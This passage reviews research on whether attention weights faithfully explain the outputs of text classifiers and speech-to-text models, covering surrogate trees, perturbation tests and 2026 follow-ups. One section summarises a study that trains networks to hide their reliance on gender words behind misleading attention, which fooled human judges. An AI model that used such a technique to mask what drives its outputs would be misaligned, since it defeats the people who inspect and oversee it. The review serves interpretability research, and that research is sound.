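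The image experiments suggest another test, for single split conditions. Suppose a tree predicts that frame 100 will be "high" because frame 90 was above level 8 one step earlier. A hybrid network takes the previous row of attention weights as an input, so one can change that row without changing the sound or the decoder's state. One could swap the weights of frames 85 to 95 with those of a low-weight stretch more than 100 frames away from frame 100, beyond the reach of filters like Chorowski and colleagues'. If the score of frame 100 drops, the network uses the earlier attention much as the tree suggests. If the score barely changes, the split condition predicts the attention without describing what causes it. The comparison should use the score before softmax, because the swap could also raise the scores of distant frames and so take weight away from frame 100.

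## Whether explaining attention explains the network's output

A surrogate tree that passed every test so far, including the swap of attention weights, would explain why the network's attention falls where it does, but not why the network then produces one phoneme rather than another. The choice of phoneme depends on a second step, in which the decoder turns the weighted mixture of encoded vectors into an output. The decoder may sometimes predict the next phoneme from the previous ones, regardless of where the attention falls. Since 2019, researchers have disagreed about how much attention weights reveal about a network's output, mostly in studies of networks that classify text.

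### Different rows with nearly the same mixture

Suppose frames 2, 3 and 4 of the invented five-frame recording belong to the same vowel, so their encoded vectors are nearly the same. The table gives each frame a vector of two numbers and compares the recording's third attention row with an altered version. Attention levels are in brackets.

| | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 | Frame 5 | Mixture |
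|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded vector | 0.10, 0.90 | 0.80, 0.30 | 0.82, 0.28 | 0.79, 0.31 | 0.40, 0.60 | – |
| Original row | 0.05 (3) | 0.20 (7) | 0.55 (10) | 0.17 (6) | 0.03 (2) | 0.76, 0.33 |
| Altered row | 0.05 (3) | 0.55 (10) | 0.07 (4) | 0.30 (8) | 0.03 (2) | 0.75, 0.34 |

Three of the five levels differ, and frame 3 drops from the highest level to "low". Yet the decoder receives almost the same mixture and would very probably produce the same phoneme. Swapping the weights of frames 1 and 2 in the original row moves much less attention (0.15 instead of 0.48), but the mixture becomes 0.66, 0.42. This mixture is about nine times as far from the original as the previous one, because frame 1 contains a different sound.

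Some changes to a row have no effect on the mixture. If a row has L positions and each encoded vector has D numbers, a change in the weights must satisfy D equations to preserve the mixture and one more to keep the sum at 1. This leaves at least L − D − 1 independent ways to change the row. With 304 frames and vectors of 100 numbers, there are at least 203. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists two proposed remedies for such problems with raw weights, which are removing the part of the weights that has no effect and taking the size of each vector into account.

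### Attention compared with other measures of importance

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention weights explain an output, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the output. They tested both expectations on networks that classified texts, answered questions or judged whether one sentence followed from another.

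One comparison measure was the gradient, or how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word while the attention stays fixed. The other was leave-one-out, the change in the output after removing the word. The table shows how well these measures agreed with attention in four cases, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The LSTM encoder reads the text in both directions, and the simple encoder processes each word separately.

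| Data | LSTM, gradient | LSTM, leave-one-out | Simple encoder, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Posts about baseball | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Hospital records with diabetes | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Questions about news articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

Jain and Wallace suspect that the LSTM causes the weak agreement. Each vector it produces can contain information about the whole text, so a high weight on the vector for "film" does not necessarily mean that the word "film" matters.

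The order of the many unimportant words can dominate Kendall's tau, a weakness it shares with the median threshold in the speech study. Jain and Wallace concede this, but point out that such noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, which was generally much higher.

To test the second expectation, they shuffled each text's weights 100 times. The output often barely changed, even when one word had received most of the attention. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for questions). They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical rows to about 0.69 for rows with no overlap, and many of the weights they found came close to that maximum. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and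 the new ones "was", but the output was the same. Such weights were harder to find for patients with diabetes, probably because a few words in their records determine the diagnosis.

### Removing weights in order of size

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set a lower standard, asking only whether the weights rank the encoded vectors by importance, regardless of how the encoder had changed the words. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and checked whether the network still chose the same class. The networks classified questions by topic and reviews by rating, with five or ten classes.

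Removing the highest attention weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one. But in networks that attended to whole sentences, removing the highest weight changed the decision in only about 9–14% of cases, even though most texts had about ten sentences or fewer.

Serrano and Smith then removed weights one after another until the decision changed. A good ranking of the weights should require few removals. Ranking by attention did better than a random order but often worse than ranking by gradient. In every network with an encoder, texts where the gradient order needed fewer removals outnumbered those where the attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1. Some networks that attended to individual words kept their decision until most of the words' weights had been removed. In networks without an encoder, decisions changed much sooner, and ranking by attention did about as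 well as ranking by gradient or better.

Removing a single frame from a speech recogniser's attention would be a poor test of whether the output depends on that attention, because neighbouring frames of the same phoneme can replace it. TIMIT marks where each phoneme starts and ends, so one could remove all of a phoneme's frames together. If the output still did not change, the decoder would probably be relying on its own state or on information that the encoder had passed to other frames.

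### What counts as a fair alternative

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the comparison with gradients but object to the search for alternative weights, because Jain and Wallace chose new weights separately for each text without showing that any trained network would produce them. Film reviews in their data average 179 words, and the classifier reduces each review to one number, so it is not surprising that many sets of weights lead to the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that an explanation need not be the only possible one.

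They first trained networks with equal weights on every word, to check whether the tasks needed attention. For diabetes, this lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) from 0.775 to 0.706. For a set of news articles, the score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so they excluded that task as a test of whether attention explains anything. They also trained eight networks from different random starting points, to see how much attention varies without any attempt to change it. Attention varied a lot between these networks for some diabetes records.

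They then trained a complete alternative network for each task, with the objective

loss = difference in output − λ × difference in attention

where both differences are from the original network, and λ sets how much the second one counts. For film reviews, the alternative network's attention had an average divergence of 0.615 from the original, and its F1 score was 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the original. For diabetes, a similar divergence (0.646) lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.690. Very different attention can therefore accompany nearly the same performance, but not in every task.

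Wiegreffe and Pinter also gave fixed attention weights to a simpler network that processed each word separately:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| The simpler network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Alternative network | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

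The simpler network performed better with the original weights than with weights it learned itself, and the alternative weights usually hurt its performance. Ordinary attention weights therefore seem to contain information about which words matter for the task. This doesn't prove that the original network's output depends on those words in the way its weights suggest.

Part of the disagreement is about what an explanation is for. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish plausible explanations, which make sense to people, from faithful ones, which describe how the network reached its output. Attention can be useful as a plausible explanation even if it isn't a faithful one.

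### Networks trained to hide what they use

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained networks to keep their attention away from words that they needed. They added a penalty to the usual training objective:

penalty = −λ log(1 − attention on the forbidden words)

One task was to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies. Pruthi and colleagues had selected the data so that gender was a useful clue. An LSTM network originally gave 50.3% of its attention to words such as "she" and "Mr", but only 0.08% with the penalty, and its accuracy stayed at 96.4%. Accuracy without access to those words was 93.3%, so the network was probably still using them.

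Three graduate students looked at highlighted biographies and judged whether gender had influenced each prediction. They answered yes for 66% of the predictions with the original attention and for none with the manipulated attention. The sample was very small, but the students agreed almost perfectly.

Pruthi and colleagues also tested networks that turn one sequence into another, which are closer to a speech recogniser. In these tests, the forbidden words for each output were the input words it should come from.

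| Task | Attention on the forbidden words | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping neighbouring words | 94.5% → 0.03% | 100% → 99.8% |
| Copying a sequence | 98.8% → 0.02% | 99.9% → 92.9% |
| Reversing a sequence | 94.1% → 0.01% | 100% → 99.8% |
| English–German translation | 20.6% → 1.1% | 24.4 → 20.6 BLEU |

Some of these networks attended one or two positions away from the correct word, because the recurrent encoder had already passed the word's information to those positions. Others put all their attention on the first position. In a classifier without such an encoder, the vectors of the forbidden words grew larger, which made up for their small attention weights.

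If a network always attends to the first position, a tree with a single rule would explain its attention completely but reveal almost nothing about its output. If attention is consistently one position away from the input that matters, a tree could correctly describe how attention moves forward, but anyone using the tree to find that input would look in the wrong place.

Attention can be misleading without any intent to deceive, unlike surrogates built to mislead. Pandey and Vashisht (2022) show in *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks* that ordinary training can produce accurate networks whose attention fails to identify the part of the input that determines the output. Training methods that concentrate attention on fewer positions reduced the problem.

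### What the dispute means for a tree surrogate

A tree only has to reproduce the attention weights that the network actually computes, so its predictions can be correct even if other weights would give the same output. On this point, Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply to Jain and Wallace also applies to tree surrogates. But if many different rows of attention weights would give nearly the same output, a tree that predicts the network's row explains little about that output.

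One can estimate how much each cell matters. Raising the weight of frame j by a small amount d, and shrinking the other weights in proportion, changes the mixture by

change in mixture = d / (1 − weight(j)) × (h(j) − mixture)

where h(j) is the frame's encoded vector. A frame therefore matters little if its vector resembles the mixture. In the original row of the five-frame example, a small increase at frame 1 changes the mixture more than five times as much as the same increase at frame 3, although frame 1 is at level 3 and frame 3 is at level 10.

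Accuracy does not reflect this difference. A better score would compare the mixture from the network's real row with the mixture from the row that the forest predicts. It would penalize attention to the wrong sound much more than small differences within a vowel. It would still not show how much the phoneme depends on the mixture, which would also require running the decoder, as in a replacement test.

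### How much cross-attention explains in speech models

Most of the early experiments used text classifiers. Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025) studied three transformers that transcribe or translate speech in *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*. Their base model has 125 million parameters, and they trained it on about 3,000 hours of English for transcription only. The small and large models have 474 million and 878 million parameters, and were trained on more than 150,000 hours of English and Italian. Both can transcribe either language and translate between them.

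Cross-attention is the decoder's attention to the encoded sound. In these models, every head in every decoder layer has its own cross-attention row, so each output has 48 rows in the base model and 192 in the large one. The recogniser in Wang and colleagues' study has only one row per output.

Papi and colleagues used a method called SPES as a reference. It divides a spectrogram (a picture of a sound's energy by time and frequency) into patches, blanks out about half of them at random, and measures how much the model's probabilities for the next output change. After 20,000 repetitions, the patches whose removal changes the output most have the highest scores. A second reference applies the same idea to the encoder's output vectors, which bypasses any mixing of sounds inside the encoder.

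These references took between 27 hours and about eight days to compute for each model and source language. Transcribing or translating the same recordings took minutes and also produced the attention weights, so attention would save a lot of time if it could replace the references.

The test recordings came from the European Parliament. The table gives the correlations between each reference and cross-attention, averaged over all heads and layers:

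| Task | Model | Correlation with the sound reference | Correlation with the encoded-vector reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English transcription | Base | 0.577 | 0.752 |
| English transcription | Small | 0.633 | 0.706 |
| English transcription | Large | 0.621 | 0.718 |
| Italian transcription | Small | 0.539 | 0.594 |
| Italian transcription | Large | 0.544 | 0.573 |
| English to Italian | Small | 0.549 | 0.659 |
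| English to Italian | Large | 0.551 | 0.683 |
| Italian to English | Small | 0.485 | 0.519 |
| Italian to English | Large | 0.492 | 0.633 |

Single heads were much less reliable, with correlations between −0.02 and 0.52 in the base model. Later decoder layers generally agreed better with the references than early ones. The higher values in the last column suggest that mixing in the encoder explains some of the gap between attention and the sound, but a considerable gap remains without that mixing.

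Papi and colleagues conclude that cross-attention accounts for 49–63% of the relevance of the input sound and 52–75% of the relevance of the encoded vectors. These percentages match the correlations in the table multiplied by 100, but the usual way to get a share of the variation is to square the correlation, which gives about 24–40% for the sound and 27–57% for the encoded vectors. "Half" is therefore too high for the sound and for most of the range for the encoded vectors.

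However, some of the disagreement may come from the reference, because blanking out half a spectrogram creates sounds unlike those in training, much as shuffling features creates impossible examples for a forest. How the reference is summarised also matters. In a preliminary test, the highest score in each stretch of time had a correlation of 0.572 with the base model's attention, and the average score had a correlation of 0.459.

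Papi and colleagues also tested the explanations more directly, by removing the parts of the recording that each explanation ranked highest, in steps of 5%, and measuring how quickly the base model's transcripts got worse. On a scale where 100 is best, cross-attention scored 41.2 and the full SPES map 91.3. But SPES scored only 52.9 when reduced to one value per moment, the most detail that attention can provide, so most of the gap comes from attention's lack of information about frequency.

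A perfect surrogate of the base model's averaged cross-attention would reproduce the same numbers, so its correlation with the sound reference would also be 0.577. Better trees therefore cannot close the gap between the attention and the reference. The gap could be much larger or smaller in Wang and colleagues' small LSTM network, where nobody has measured it.

### Evidence from 2026

Engineers still use cross-attention to estimate which sounds produced which words. *NPUsper* (2026) uses it to check the output of the speech recogniser Whisper on mobile devices, and reports that attention follows the recording for ordinary words but spreads out for punctuation. *Listening with Attention* (2026) builds explanations for such recognisers by giving more weight to concentrated attention, and can also use causal checks to adjust each layer's contribution. A reliable alignment is enough to find when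 somebody said a word, but explaining why the recogniser chose that word also requires evidence that the output depends on the sound at that point.

That dependence can vary within one type of system. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026) compares attention with the effect of interventions in networks that detect fake speech. The correlation between the two was 0.62 for replayed recordings (the "physical access" setting) but −0.28 for artificial speech ("logical access"). The second value is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and the p-values suggest that each correlation comes from only about a dozen data points. In these networks, stable attention was not necessarily faithful.

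Nearly the same attention can also accompany different outputs, the opposite of Jain and Wallace's result. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) describes a language model instructed not to use a certain word. The model's average attention to that word in the instruction was 0.011 when it used the word and 0.012 when it didn't, and its attention to "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. Averages over heads could hide a difference in a few of them, but a surrogate fitted to these averages would give practically the same explanation for both outcomes.

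Interventions are now the usual way to settle whether explaining attention explains the output, but they must suit the network. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful only if it predicts the effects of interventions that training has prepared the model for. This resembles Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to attention weights that no trained network would produce. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) adds a useful precaution by confirming that an intervention has moved the attention (by 16–24% in its experiments) before looking for a change in behaviour.

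For a speech recogniser, one could replace an attention row with the row the same network produces when another speaker reads the same sentence, after aligning the phonemes. The new row would be realistic, but its levels would differ at many frames. If the output stayed the same, those differences would not matter for the transcript, however well a tree could predict them.
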